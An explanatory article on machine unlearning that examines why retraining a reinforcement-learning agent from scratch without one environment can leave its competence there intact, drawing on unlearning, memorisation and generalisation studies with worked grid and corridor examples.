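# Why retraining from scratch can fail to remove a learned behaviour

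## What is retraining from scratch supposed to remove?

Retraining from scratch is a method for removing something unwanted from a machine-learning model. The developer discards the trained model, removes whatever taught the unwanted thing from the training material, and trains a new model on the rest. This is expensive, often prohibitively so for large systems, but researchers generally treat it as the surest method available because a model cannot learn from material it was never trained on. Yet the behaviour sometimes reappears. In *Reinforcement Unlearning*, Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2023) trained software agents in a set of simulated places, then trained new agents from scratch with one place left out. The new agents did almost as well in the missing place as the old ones had, even though nothing from the old agents was carried over.

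### A small navigation example

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and reward. The system, called an *agent*, chooses actions step by step. On a ten-by-ten grid with obstacles on some squares and a destination on another, much like the grids in Ye and colleagues' experiments, the actions are moves up, down, left or right. The *environment* is the world the agent acts in, and it has four parts: the states the agent can be in, the actions open to it, a transition function that gives the next state after each action, and a reward function that assigns a number to what the agent does. If the agent loses one point for each step and earns fifty for arriving, it collects the most reward by taking a short route. Two grids with obstacles in different places are two environments. They have the same states and actions but different transition functions,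 because some moves that work in one are blocked by an obstacle in the other.

The agent's *policy* is the learned rule that gives its action in each state. In these experiments the policy comes from a neural network, which takes in a description of the state and puts out one number per action. That number, written Q(s, a), estimates how much reward the agent will collect in total if it takes action a in state s. Mostly the agent picks the action with the highest estimate. The network's *weights* are the adjustable numbers inside it, and learning consists in changing them. After a step that leads from state s to state s′ and brings reward r, training shifts the weights so as to shrink the squared gap

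[r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]²

where the maximum runs over the next actions a′, and γ, the discount factor, makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones. In words, the estimate before the step should agree with the reward that arrived plus the best estimate after it. Nothing in the formula mentions which grid the step came from. One set of weights serves every grid, and a step in any of them changes it.

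The network computes intermediate features between input and output. These features, which nobody designs, make up its *representation* of the state. An agent that has practised in many grids may well learn to compute something like "obstacle directly ahead", because such a feature improves its estimates in every grid.

Suppose the grids are the floor plans of twenty buildings, and the owner of building 7 asks for it to be removed from the agent. Building 7 is then the *removed environment*, and the other nineteen are the *remaining environments*.

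### Exact unlearning, and why retraining is the yardstick

Machine unlearning is the field that studies such requests. Much of its early motivation was legal. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have companies erase their personal data. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) recounts that researchers often read this right as covering trained models too, though lawyers still debate that reading. Destroying a whole model because one of many thousands of contributors objects would be extreme, so the technical question is whether a developer can remove one person's contribution and keep the rest.

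Let A be the training procedure, D everything it trains on, and U the part to remove. Retraining from scratch runs A on D without U, starting from fresh weights, and produces A(D ∖ U). The field defines success as *exact unlearning*, which means producing a model indistinguishable from that one. Because the initial weights and the order of the examples are random, two runs on the same data give slightly different networks, so the definition compares probability distributions. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) defines exact unlearning as requiring that the distribution over weights from an unlearning method equal the distribution from retraining, for every D and every subset U of D.

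Large models can rarely meet this strict condition, so most work uses an approximate one. A popular form borrows from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much a computation can reveal about any single record. For any set of possible models, the probability that the unlearning method produces a model in that set must be at most e^ε times the probability for retraining, plus a small δ, and the same must hold with the two swapped. Setting ε and δ to zero recovers the exact condition, so *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (2025) describes retraining as achieving (0, 0)-unlearning.

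Retraining meets the definition trivially, because the definition names retraining as the target. It is therefore also the standard for methods that need less computation, which adjust the weights of the existing model and are judged by how close they come to A(D ∖ U). Many papers call retraining the "gold standard", a phrase that Bogen and colleagues keep in quotation marks. Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026) point out in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* that closeness in weights is such a poor guide to behaviour that researchers usually retrain a model anyway for comparison, which uses the computation that unlearning was meant to save.

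The reasoning for using retraining as the standard is still sound, within limits. Once the developer has fixed the remaining data and the procedure, A(D ∖ U) is the same whatever U contained. If Building 7 had had a different floor plan, the retrained agent would be the same. No method that starts from the old weights guarantees this automatically.

### Fine-tuning can cover a behaviour and leave it in place

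*Fine-tuning* takes less compute than retraining from scratch. It continues training an existing model on a small new dataset, usually with smaller changes to the weights at each step. A developer could take the agent that knows all twenty buildings and train it a little longer to do badly in building 7. But the starting weights already hold the behaviour, so the smallest change that satisfies the new training may hide the behaviour and leave the computation that produces it intact.

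Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024) found experimental evidence for this worry in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*. In one experiment, they fine-tuned a small language model that had learned mainly to count the letter a in a string, so that it would count the letter b instead. The fine-tuning strings always contained exactly one more b than a, so the model could get the right answer by counting the a's and adding one, and it largely did. The team calls this added step a "wrapper". When fine-tuning had used a low learning rate (small weight changes), deleting between five and fifteen neurons was enough to restore the old skill, and a simple linear readout from the intermediate layers could still recover the number of a's, so the model still represented that number after its behaviour had changed.

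Another of their experiments is closer to the question here because it includes a control that never learned the behaviour. The team trained models to write simple children's stories, some with plot twists, fine-tuned them to stop writing twists, and then trained them to write twists again to see how fast the behaviour returned. The control model had trained on the same kind of stories with the twists left out. Under one of the fine-tuning protocols, both models began with twists in 12% of their stories. After 30 steps of renewed training, the fine-tuned model had reached 56% and the control 31%. After 300 steps the figures were 69% and 44%, and by 3,000 the control had caught up. Nearly all the published percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each is based on very few stories, so the exact gaps are unreliable. The direction is more reliable, because the models fine-tuned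 under all six variants stayed ahead of the control at both 30 and 300 steps.

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) tested whether better fine-tuning would fully remove a skill, by giving fine-tuning the best target it could have. The team trained one language model of 100 million parameters on a billion tokens (word fragments) of English and a billion of Korean, and an "oracle" of the same design on the English alone. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model to copy the oracle's outputs on both languages until the two models' outputs were nearly identical. Judged by its outputs, the bilingual model had lost its Korean. But when the team trained both models on Korean text for 500 steps, the fine-tuned model learned the language much faster than the oracle did. A freshly initialised network that had also been trained to copy the oracle learned Korean at roughly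 the oracle's pace. The two copies had the same teacher but different starting weights, so the old weights are the most likely cause of the fine-tuned model's head start. The same pattern appeared with arithmetic, where the skills to be removed were multiplication and division.

Relearning speed is an indirect measure, and these are very small models. But Jang (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, reached a similar conclusion about image classifiers by trying to restore the supposedly unlearned information from a model's internal features. Most of the 12 unlearning methods Jang examined allowed a high rate of restoration. So did retraining that began from a pretrained checkpoint, a saved model that already has general visual features. A developer who downloads a pretrained model and repeats only the last stage of training is therefore not retraining from scratch, and keeps whatever the model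 learned in the earlier stages.

Retraining from scratch has an advantage over fine-tuning because a new network has no old behaviour underneath to uncover. But the new network may still learn the same behaviour.

### Influence, competence and disposition

The owner of building 7 may only want nothing in the agent to derive from the building's floor plan, which is a demand about the *influence* of particular data. An owner who worries about burglars wants the agent to be unable to find its way around the building, which is a demand about *competence*. The developer may want to remove a *disposition*, a tendency to act in a certain way. Suppose the agent picked up in building 7 a habit of cutting through private offices whenever that saves a few steps, and the developer wants the habit gone from every building. The agent can lose this habit and still be able to find the route through an office.

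Retraining without building 7 guarantees the removal of influence, but not the other two. The definition of exact unlearning sets no requirement for how well the new agent does in building 7 or what it does when it passes an office in building 12.

Retraining without an example meets the definition whether or not the model's behaviour changes. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) considers a picture of a cat labelled "chair". A classifier will call that cat a chair only if it trained on that picture, so retraining without the picture removes the mistake. If the picture left out is instead an ordinary cat with the right label, the new classifier will most likely still say "cat", because the other cats in the data taught it what cats look like.

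To remove a whole behaviour, Triantafillou and colleagues propose a different target, the model that would result from training without any example of the behaviour in D, including those nobody has identified. In principle, this works for behaviours that come from an identifiable part of the data. It fails for finding one's way around a building, because all twenty buildings are examples of that behaviour and removing them would leave nothing to train on. They exclude such cases from their proposal, citing edge detection in images as a capability that no natural subset of the data accounts for.

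A model can also lose a competence while keeping the influence of the data that taught it. Yoon and colleagues imagine a model trained on unauthorised solutions to mathematical problems. A developer can make it fail on those problems and report success, even though it keeps the general reasoning skill it gained from the solutions. By the definition, the model may keep that skill only if a model retrained without the solutions would also have it.

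Dispositions are harder still to trace to particular training data. The agent learned to cut through offices in every building where an office lay on the shortest route, because it lost a point for each step. Somebody also has to decide what counts as the habit, such as whether an unlocked corridor with a "staff only" sign is a private office. Bogen and colleagues describe the same problem with Spiderman. If a company removes every copyrighted picture of him it can find and retrains its image generator, the data will still include photographs of people in Spiderman costumes at Halloween.

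People dispute whether a behaviour that survives in this way is a failure of retraining or only of the person who asked for the wrong thing. Retraining removes what the model would not have learned without U. If training in the nineteen remaining buildings also rewards avoiding obstacles and heading for the destination, a new network will learn the features and policy for doing so. These will work in building 7 because they aren't specific to any one building. This can happen even if no trace of the old agent survives. Retraining should remove whatever could be learned only in building 7, such as the position of a storeroom that no general rule would predict. The result therefore depends at least as much on what stays in the training as on what the developer takes out. A developer who wants to remove a competence or habit has to find and remove everything it can be learned from, or train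 against it directly, and in either case has to test the new agent in building 7.

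## What did Ye and colleagues find when they retrained without one environment?

Ye, Zhu and colleagues devised two ways to make an existing agent do badly in a chosen environment. They presented the work in February 2025 at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium, a computer-security conference. Retraining from scratch was the obvious comparison, so they also retrained an agent without the chosen environment and tested it there. This test was not the paper's main purpose, and they reported its results in less detail than those for their own methods.

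Their concern was privacy. In one of their examples, an agent learning to navigate from street photographs also learns the locations of restricted areas. The owner of a restricted area might then ask the developer to make the agent forget it.

### Three tasks with many layouts each

To remove one environment and keep the rest, the team needed tasks that each have many environments. They rejected Atari games and similar standard tests because each provides only one. They wrote the first task themselves, a grid world where the agent has to get past obstacles to a fixed destination. The second uses VirtualHome, an existing simulator of household activities, and the third uses MazeExplorer, which generates three-dimensional mazes where the agent has to collect a set number of keys. In all three, the agent can move forward, backward, left or right. The grid-world network receives a short list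 of numbers describing the agent's situation, while the networks for the other two receive an image.

The team placed obstacles in each environment at random, then inspected the layouts by hand to eliminate any spots completely enclosed by obstacles. Within a task, the environments share the same states and actions, like the grids in the previous section, though the team's formal definition allows their rewards to differ. Because the same random procedure produced every layout, the removed environment was a typical member of its set.

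The agents learned by *deep Q-learning*, the training method behind the squared-gap formula in the previous section. Each adjustment averages the squared gap over a batch of recorded steps, each consisting of a state, the action taken, the reward and the next state.

Ye and colleagues judged the agents mainly by how many steps they took to finish the task and how much total reward they collected, averaged over 100 repetitions. An earlier version of the paper has tables showing how the original agents did before the team removed anything. In these tables, the environment chosen for removal is always number 1.

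| Task | Environments | Average steps in environment 1 | Average steps in each of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world (10 × 10) | 20 | 19.3 | 19.3 to 25.8 |
| VirtualHome | 10 | 26.3 | 21.3 to 33.4 |
| MazeExplorer | 10 | 35.2 | 33.1 to 38.9 |

Steps are easier to interpret than rewards because the reward scale seems to change between experiments. The original grid-world agent's average reward is about −51 in these tables, but the average for the grid-world agents is about +25 in a chart in the same version of the paper.

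### Retraining, step by step

In the slides for their conference talk, Ye and colleagues call the retraining baseline "learning from scratch". For the grid world, they train an agent in all twenty grids and measure its steps and reward in grid 1. They then train a new agent from random weights in grids 2 to 20 and make the same measurements in grid 1.

Call the first agent's average number of steps in grid 1 S(all), and the second agent's S(all but 1). The *leave-one-out effect* is the difference in behaviour between an agent trained on all the environments and one trained on all but the removed one. For steps it is

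S(all but 1) − S(all).

A large positive value would mean that the first agent had learned something useful for grid 1 by training there, and could not have learned it in the other grids. The second agent's score in grid 1 is also its *zero-shot performance*, meaning how well an agent does in an environment where it has never trained.

The original agent may have influenced the new one more than this description suggests. In the earlier version, Ye and colleagues write that retraining used stored experience from the remaining environments, with no new interaction with any environment. If the original agent collected that experience, its path through grids 2 to 20 depended partly on what it had learned in grid 1. It passed on no weights, but it may have affected which steps the new agent learned from. The effect is probably small, because deep Q-learning calculates its estimates from the best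 next action, regardless of what the old agent did next. With enough varied records, the estimates should be much the same whichever agent collected the data. A stricter version of the experiment would still let the new agent explore the remaining grids for itself.

In all three tasks, the new agent's performance in the removed environment was "nearly unchanged", so the leave-one-out effect was close to zero. The team published this comparison only as a chart, so the exact size of the remaining gap is unclear. The earlier version also included a simulated aircraft-landing task, which had the same outcome.

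The team also ran an agent that picked its moves at random, to represent complete forgetting, and it could need several thousand steps to finish a task. They left it out of the charts because its results would have made the other methods hard to see. By comparison, even if "nearly unchanged" means a few extra steps, the retrained agent had kept almost all the competence of the original.

The retrained agents had never seen the removed environment, yet they behaved much like agents that had trained there. This conflicts with the team's own picture of forgetting. In one of their slides, an agent that has never seen its environment acts at random and earns little. Ye and colleagues concluded that retraining is an ineffective way to unlearn an environment.

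### The explanation and the test with unseen grids

They attribute this to general rules that an agent learns in every environment and can apply in a new one. In the grid world, the rules are to avoid obstacles and to reach the target as fast as possible. Grid 1 was only one of twenty environments where the agent could learn them, so removing it made little difference.

Suppose the agent stands directly to the left of an obstacle and the destination lies further to the right. It has met this situation many times in grids 2 to 20, where moving right gained nothing and going around let it reach the destination. A network with fixed weights always gives the same output for the same input, so if the situation produces the same input in grid 1, the agent will go around the obstacle there too.

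This depends on what the input contains, which Ye and colleagues describe as the relevant features of the environment. If it includes nearby obstacles and the direction of the destination, one rule can work in every grid. If it held only the agent's coordinates, the network would receive the same input on the same square of every grid, and would have to favour the same move there.

The team's other baseline also starts from fresh weights, but it trains in all the environments and reverses the training objective for steps in the removed one, so that training pushes the agent to do badly there. The resulting agent did considerably worse in the removed environment and remained effective in the others. An agent can do this only if something in its input differs between environments, so the input cannot have consisted of coordinates alone. The result also means that the ordinary retrained agent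 did not have to do well in the removed environment. It did so because nothing in its training discouraged it from applying what it had learned in the other environments.

If the explanation is right, agents should do well in any new grid from the same generator, whether or not someone has asked for its removal. Ye and colleagues write that agents perform well in unseen environments, and they ran a grid-world test with 20 training environments and 5 unseen ones. They designed the test to check their own unlearning methods, so its agents had already been through one of them. If such agents can still find their way in new grids, they must have some general skill. But the test did not include agents retrained from scratch, or compare agents that had more or less opportunity to acquire the skill.

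The retraining comparison is arguably the better evidence for generalisation. The retrained agent never trained in grid 1, so the comparison measures its zero-shot performance there after training in nineteen other grids, with an agent that did train in grid 1 as the reference.

### Gaps in the evidence

The most direct way to test whether general rules explain the result would be to vary the number of remaining environments. A researcher could train separate agents in one, two, five and nineteen grids, then test them all in grid 1. An agent trained in one grid can succeed by memorising a route, which would be of little use elsewhere. If the agents learn general rules, performance in grid 1 should improve as the number of training grids rises. Ye and colleagues did vary the number of environments in one experiment, but only to measure computing time. Going by the earlier tables, nineteen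 environments remained in the grid world and nine in each of the other two tasks. Nine was apparently enough in those tasks, but the three tasks differ in so many other ways that comparing them doesn't show how much the number matters.

In an appendix, the team looked at an agent that had only one environment and then had to forget particular aspects of it. If the explanation is right, retraining might have worked better there, because the agent would have had no other environments to learn from. But the team didn't test a retrained agent in that experiment.

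There may also have been little to learn about grid 1. On an empty ten-by-ten grid, no two squares are more than 18 moves apart. The original agent needed 19.3 steps in grid 1 and an average of 20.2 in the other nineteen. If the start and the destination were in opposite corners, the obstacles added only a step or two, and knowing where they were could hardly have saved more than that. A leave-one-out effect near zero would then be due as much to how easy the grids were as to retraining. Grid 17 would have been a harder test, since the original agent needed 25.8 steps there and its average reward was −110.5, compared with −44 in grid 1.

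This possibility is compatible with the team's explanation, since general rules are enough to solve an easy grid. But it limits how far the result extends, because a retrained agent should do worse when the removed environment holds something that no other could teach, like the position of the storeroom in building 7. The published experiments do not include such a case, so they don't show how much the result depends on the environments being similar.

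Two agents can also take the same number of steps but behave differently. An empty ten-by-ten grid has 48,620 different 18-move routes between opposite corners, so two agents could both take a shortest route and share almost no squares between the first move and the last. The original agent might have learned a particular route through grid 1 that the retrained agent never takes, and the average number of steps would not reveal it. In the earlier version, Ye and colleagues calculated the share of an agent's moves that it made again from the same squares after unlearning. Their tables report this share for agents altered by their own two methods. The same figure for the retrained agent would have shown whether it had lost the details of grid 1 while keeping the skill. The team acknowledges that its measures may not capture every aspect of an agent's behaviour.

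The same gap affects the privacy concern that motivated the work. An owner who wants to keep a restricted area's location secret needs to know whether the agent's behaviour reveals it, and the number of steps to a destination is at best an indirect clue. The team tests this separately by trying to reconstruct a layout from the agent's moves, but the claim that retraining changes almost nothing is about performance.

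The team also did not measure representations, so its explanation of what the agents learned internally rests only on steps and rewards. An agent might succeed in grid 1 because its network computes a feature for "obstacle ahead", or because it has a cruder habit, such as moving towards the destination and sidestepping whenever it gets stuck. Both strategies would produce similar average step counts, but they would probably transfer differently to a maze full of dead ends. To tell them apart, researchers could examine the hidden layers of the original and retrained agents, for instance with a linear readout like the one Jain and colleagues used to find the count of a's in their fine-tuned language model. If both agents represented obstacles in grid 1 equally well, the team's account would be much stronger.

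To test whether the result depends on the learning algorithm, the team tried two alternatives in the grid world, described in another appendix. One was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adjusts the probabilities of actions directly and keeps each change small. The other was deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which trains one network to choose actions and a second to judge them. The team used only deep Q-learning for the household and maze tasks. The explanation does not depend on any feature peculiar to that algorithm, so there is no particular reason to expect a different outcome with others, but these experiments don't test that for those two tasks.

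The largest limit is that the behaviour that survived retraining was an ordinary ability, such as finding a destination or collecting keys, which every remaining environment rewarded and the developer wanted the agent to keep everywhere else. The paper comes closest to testing knowledge peculiar to one environment in an additional study with MovieLens, a collection of film ratings, where each user counts as an environment and the state consists of the films that person has watched and rated. One user's odd tastes are harder to learn from other users than obstacle avoidance is from other grids. But the finding that retraining leaves performance nearly unchanged comes from tasks in which the environments shared a goal and the removed environment taught the agent no harmful habit that the others did not also teach.

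## Why can an agent do well in an environment it was never trained in?

According to Ye and colleagues, their retrained agents lost almost no performance because they learned what they needed for the missing environment from the remaining ones. A short formula separates what retraining removes from what it leaves.

Write J(π, u) for the total reward that policy π collects in environment u, averaged over many attempts. Let "full" be the policy of an agent trained in every environment, and "retrained" the policy of a new agent trained in every environment except u. Measured in reward, the leave-one-out effect is

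J(full, u) − J(retrained, u).

The terms are in the opposite order from those in the formula for steps, so a positive value still means that the retrained agent does worse. Each J should also be an average over several training runs.

To see how much of the original competence the retrained agent's zero-shot performance, J(retrained, u), amounts to, compare both agents with one that moves at random:

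J(full, u) − J(random, u) = [J(full, u) − J(retrained, u)] + [J(retrained, u) − J(random, u)]

The left side is the original agent's total gain in u from training. On the right, the leave-one-out effect is the part of that gain that retraining removes. The rest is the new agent's gain in u from training in the other environments, which remains even if the developer deletes all the data from u.

### Ten corridors

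Suppose an agent is trained in ten corridors of five cells each. It starts at one end and the goal is at the other, to the east in five corridors and to the west in the other five. The agent can step east or west and loses one point per step, and a step into the wall leaves it in place. The shortest route takes four steps. The developer then removes corridor ten and retrains the agent in the other nine.

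Suppose first that the agent keeps a table with a separate entry for every combination of corridor, cell and action. Training in corridors one to nine leaves the entries for corridor ten at their starting values. If those values are all equal and the agent breaks ties by tossing a coin, it wanders at random in corridor ten.

To find how long that takes, number the cells 0 to 4 from the start and let E(k) be the expected number of steps from cell k to the goal. In cell 0, half of all moves run into the wall, so

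E(0) = 1 + ½E(0) + ½E(1), which gives E(0) − E(1) = 2.

In the cells between the ends, E(k) = 1 + ½E(k−1) + ½E(k+1), which rearranges to

E(k) − E(k+1) = [E(k−1) − E(k)] + 2.

Each one-cell advance therefore takes an average of two more steps than the one before. The four advances take 2, 4, 6 and 8 steps, or 20 in all.

Now suppose the agent's only input is whether the goal lies east or west. The remaining corridors include goals in both directions, so the retrained agent learns to walk towards the goal and crosses corridor ten in 4 steps. The original agent also needed 4 steps with either kind of input. The leave-one-out effect is therefore 16 points for the agent with the table and zero for the agent that receives the direction, although the developer removed the same corridor in both cases. Both retrained agents satisfy the definition of exact unlearning.

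We can now add a shortcut to corridor ten. The agent gets a third action, pushing the side wall, which wastes a step in corridors one to nine. In the start cell of corridor ten, pushing opens a passage to the cell next to the goal, and a red mark on the floor, which is part of the agent's input, shows where. The fully trained agent pushes, steps once and reaches the goal after 2 steps. The retrained agent has learned only that pushing wastes a step, so it misses the shortcut but still reaches the goal by walking, in 4 steps, provided that the unfamiliar mark doesn't disrupt its behaviour.

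The leave-one-out effect of u can be zero even if the agent learned something from u. If corridor nine had the same mark and the same passage as corridor ten, dropping either one alone would change nothing, because the agent could learn the shortcut in the other. An agent retrained without both would not learn the shortcut. If two owners of similar buildings each asked for removal, each would be told, correctly, that their building had made no difference.

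### The same subtraction for single examples

Researchers who study classifiers use almost the same formula. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) defines how much a training procedure memorises a labelled example as the probability that the classifier labels the example correctly after training with it, minus the probability after training without it. So if the rest of the data doesn't help predict a label, the classifier can get that label right only by memorising it. *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024) applies the same score to unlearning.

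Measuring the score directly requires retraining a separate set of models for every example, so a usable estimate for 50,000 examples would take millions of training runs. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, found a method that needs far fewer. They trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, giving each network a random 70% of the pictures. For every picture, they then compared the networks that had trained on it with those that had not. About 32% of the pictures scored 0.3 or more, meaning that leaving the picture out lowered the chance of a correct label by at least 30 percentage points. For the other two thirds, the networks relied mostly on the remaining pictures.

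The same design would work for environments. Ye and colleagues measured the effect of retraining for only one of twenty grids. Training 200 agents, each in a random fourteen of the grids, would estimate that effect for all twenty. They report roughly 199 seconds for one retraining run, so 200 runs would take about eleven hours of computing.

It would also detect some of the overlap that dropping one environment at a time misses. In the example with two shortcuts, suppose each agent trains in seven corridors. If corridor ten is one of them and the other six are drawn at random, corridor nine is left out a third of the time. Corridor ten makes a difference of 2 points in those cases and none in the rest, so its average effect is two thirds of a point, while the ordinary formula gives zero.

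### How many environments are enough

The table agent fails in a new corridor however many others it has practised in. A neural network can do better, but it too may memorise the levels it trains on. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, measured this with CoinRun, a simple video game they wrote. The agent controls a character that has to run past obstacles to a coin at the far end, and touching an obstacle ends the attempt. A program generates the levels, so the team could train agents on anything from 100 levels to an unlimited number, then test them on new ones. Every agent trained for 256 million steps. The team also tested agents in random mazes, where the agent could see only the cells around it.

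The difference between the scores on seen and unseen levels is a good estimate of the average leave-one-out effect, which is how much the score on a training level drops when an agent is retrained without it. Suppose a developer removes one training level at random and retrains. All levels come from the same generator, so the removed level is just another unseen level for the new agent. The new agent's expected score on it is therefore the same as on any unseen level, and this is close to the original agent's score on unseen levels because removing one level out of hundreds makes little difference. The table gives the percentage of levels completed by agents with the better of two network designs.

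| Game | Training levels | Seen levels | Unseen levels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | 100 | 99.4 | 66.6 | 32.8 |
| CoinRun | 1,000 | 97.7 | 84.8 | 12.9 |
| CoinRun | 16,000 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 0.3 |
| Mazes | 1,000 | 92.1 | 68.1 | 24.0 |
| Mazes | 16,000 | 99.2 | 87.5 | 11.7 |
| Mazes | 128,000 | 99.1 | 99.1 | 0.0 |

When an agent trains on 100 CoinRun levels, retraining from scratch without one of them should lower success on that level by about 33 percentage points on average. With 16,000 levels, omitting one should make almost no difference. Even the agents trained on 100 levels finished two thirds of the levels they had never seen. In a harder version of the game, with moving monsters and coins scattered over platforms, agents trained on 100 levels scored 14.0 on those levels and 2.2 on unseen ones, so retraining without a level would have removed most of their ability on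 it.

The maze results are also evidence that practice in one level helps in another. Agents trained on 16,000 mazes had a sixteenth as much practice in each maze as agents trained on 1,000, yet they did better on their own training mazes than the other agents did on theirs. Some of the original agent's skill in any one maze must therefore have come from practice in the others.

Network design and training methods, as well as the number of levels, affect how well an agent does on levels it has never seen. After training on 4,000 CoinRun levels, agents with the weaker network design scored 11.8 points lower on unseen levels than on seen ones, compared with 1.8 points lower for the better design. With 500 levels, Cobbe and colleagues narrowed the difference by penalising large weights, masking random patches of the image and, most effectively, making the agent's actions more random during training.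 Developers want these improvements because they make agents more reliable in new places. But each of them should also make retraining less effective at removing a competence, since the agent will depend less on any particular level.

The nineteen grids that remained in Ye and colleagues' experiment were enough for general skill, although these standards suggest that far more would be needed. One likely reason is that the grid-world network receives only ten numbers, chosen to describe the relevant features of the situation. A CoinRun agent receives a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, or 12,288 numbers, and has to learn which of them matter. Mistakes are also more serious in CoinRun, where one collision ends the attempt. The size of the input can't be the whole explanation, though, because nine remaining environments were enough for Ye and colleagues' household and maze agents, which also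 received images.

### Which environments remain

In a follow-up, *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, an overlapping team (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the work to 16 games and found that agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to do equally well on seen and unseen ones. In another experiment, the agents always played the levels in the same order, moving on when they completed one and returning to the first when they failed. They became competent at the early levels but rarely got past the twentieth. When the team shuffled the order, the agents turned out to have learned almost nothing that worked on levels in general. They had played about as many levels as there were grids in Ye and colleagues' experiment, but the outcome was the opposite.

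How the developer chooses the training levels can matter as much as how many there are. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) compares several ways of choosing them for Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares, and tests the agents on levels designed by people. On the first of these test levels, agents trained on randomly generated levels never succeeded, while agents trained with either of two methods that favour levels where the agent still has much to learn always succeeded. On another test level, every method failed. To predict what will survive retraining, a developer therefore needs to know which of the remaining environments the agent will practise in, and how often.

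Levels can also differ in their rules instead of their layout. In *Witness* (2026), a study of puzzle games, agents improved by training on a fixed set of boards, and the gains carried over to unseen boards with the same rules. The performance gap between trained and unseen boards did not grow during training, so *Witness* concludes that adding more boards is unnecessary and variety in the rules matters more. The older agents, by contrast, needed thousands of levels. However, the *Witness* agent could already complete a few levels before any reinforcement learning, so it probably started with useful knowledge.

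Similarly, *Robot Generalization Beyond Volume* (2026) proposes that, for a fixed amount of data, robots will succeed more often in unfamiliar settings if the data come from more people, places and objects. This is still a hypothesis, although the paper cites earlier work in which robots handled new cases better as the variety of environments and objects increased. If it is right, an agent's competence in u could depend heavily on how varied the remaining data are, even when the amount of data is the same.

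### What the input lets the agent learn

As in Ye and colleagues' grids, one rule can work everywhere only if the input allows it. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) states that without enough structure or prior information, an agent cannot generalise from a few environments to a new one at all. The corridor table has no such structure, because its entries for one corridor are unrelated to those for another.

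An agent may ignore a useful feature of its input and rely on a different one. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a small cross-shaped grid, where the agent starts at the end of one arm and has to reach the centre. Each of the four training environments has its own starting arm and background colour. The best route in each environment repeats a single move, so an agent can succeed by learning which move goes with which colour and ignoring its position. The standard agents mastered all four environments but failed in a fifth with a white background, even though they could have used their position to choose the right move.

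The team fixed this by letting the agent explore for a random number of steps before each training attempt, then starting the attempt wherever it had ended up. The agent now had to make different moves on the same colour, so colour no longer predicted the right move, and the agent coped with the white background. The same method improved results in a larger test with four connected rooms, where the team trained agents on 200 layouts and tested them on 200 others. Wider exploration alone helped less, because it led agents through situations whose value they estimated badly.

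Two developers could therefore retrain in the same remaining environments and get different results in u if one agent explored more than the other. Exploration also matters for the stored experience that Ye and colleagues used for retraining. If the original agent had mostly recorded its best routes, the new one would have been more likely to learn accidental patterns like the colours. The new agent's success in the removed environment suggests that the records were varied enough to prevent this, or that the input contained few such patterns.

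### Whether learned features carry over

An agent can also carry over part of what it has learned without being able to act on it immediately. Wang, Miahi and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Properties of Neural Network Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach one location in a maze, froze the layers that compute the representation, and trained new final layers to reach a different location. The input image showed the agent's position but not the goal, so the original policy could not detect that the goal had moved. They tested whether agents with the old features learned faster than a network trained from scratch.

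Whether the old features helped with a new goal depended on details of the network. With ReLU, a common type of unit, they made learning slower than starting from scratch, unless the first round of training had included a well-chosen extra prediction task. With a type of unit that keeps only a few features active at a time, the features transferred reliably, with or without the extra task. ReLU features did better than these sparse ones when the new goal was very similar to the old one, and much worse when it was less similar. The team compared 150 representations across 173 goals, so the pattern doesn't rest on one or two training runs, but almost all of the evidence comes from a single maze.

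Transfer between different games is less predictable. In *How Transferable Are the Representations Learned by Deep Q Agents?*, Tyo and Lipton (2020) tested this on three Atari games, *Berzerk*, *Krull* and *River Raid*. They copied the first two or four layers of a trained five-layer network into a new one, gave the other layers fresh random weights, and trained the new network on the same game or another. Over 111 trials, the copied layers made little difference in *Berzerk*, helped in *Krull* and hurt in *River Raid*. When two layers were copied and frozen, features from *Berzerk* improved learning in *Krull*, but features from *Krull* did not help in *Berzerk*.

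These results are preliminary, with only three runs per setting, and some are odd. In *River Raid*, frozen layers did badly even when they came from an agent that had mastered *River Raid*, so failure to transfer is weak evidence that two games have nothing in common. Both studies also measure how quickly an agent learns with further training, not its zero-shot performance. Still, they cast doubt on whether Ye and colleagues' result would hold for every set of environments, since even features from the same maze sometimes did harm.

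The corridors show why transfer can work in only one direction. An agent trained in corridors one to nine can walk to the goal in corridor ten, but an agent trained only in corridor ten learns to push the wall at the start. If it has tied that habit to the start cell rather than the red mark, it will push a solid wall in corridor one for ever. So a developer who knows that training in u helps elsewhere can't infer from this whether training elsewhere will help in u.

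Feldman and Zhang found a related reason to retrain the whole network. To save computing, they kept the representation from a network trained on all the pictures and retrained only the last layer on each random subset. This shortcut completely failed to detect which pictures the network had memorised. They conclude that most memorisation happens in the deeper layers, so a developer who retrains only the last layer would see a small leave-one-out effect even for a highly influential example.

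### When retraining should remove a behaviour

We can combine these results by following the agent through u one state at a time. We assume that the agent has no memory, so its action depends only on its current input, and that it has learned the remaining environments well.

Suppose every input the agent receives along its route in the left-out environment u also occurs in the remaining environments, and the same action is best there. The retrained agent will then take the same route as the original, and the leave-one-out effect is zero. This is the case for the corridor agent that receives the goal's direction. The argument applies whether or not anyone wants the behaviour, so an unwanted goal can carry over just as a useful skill can.

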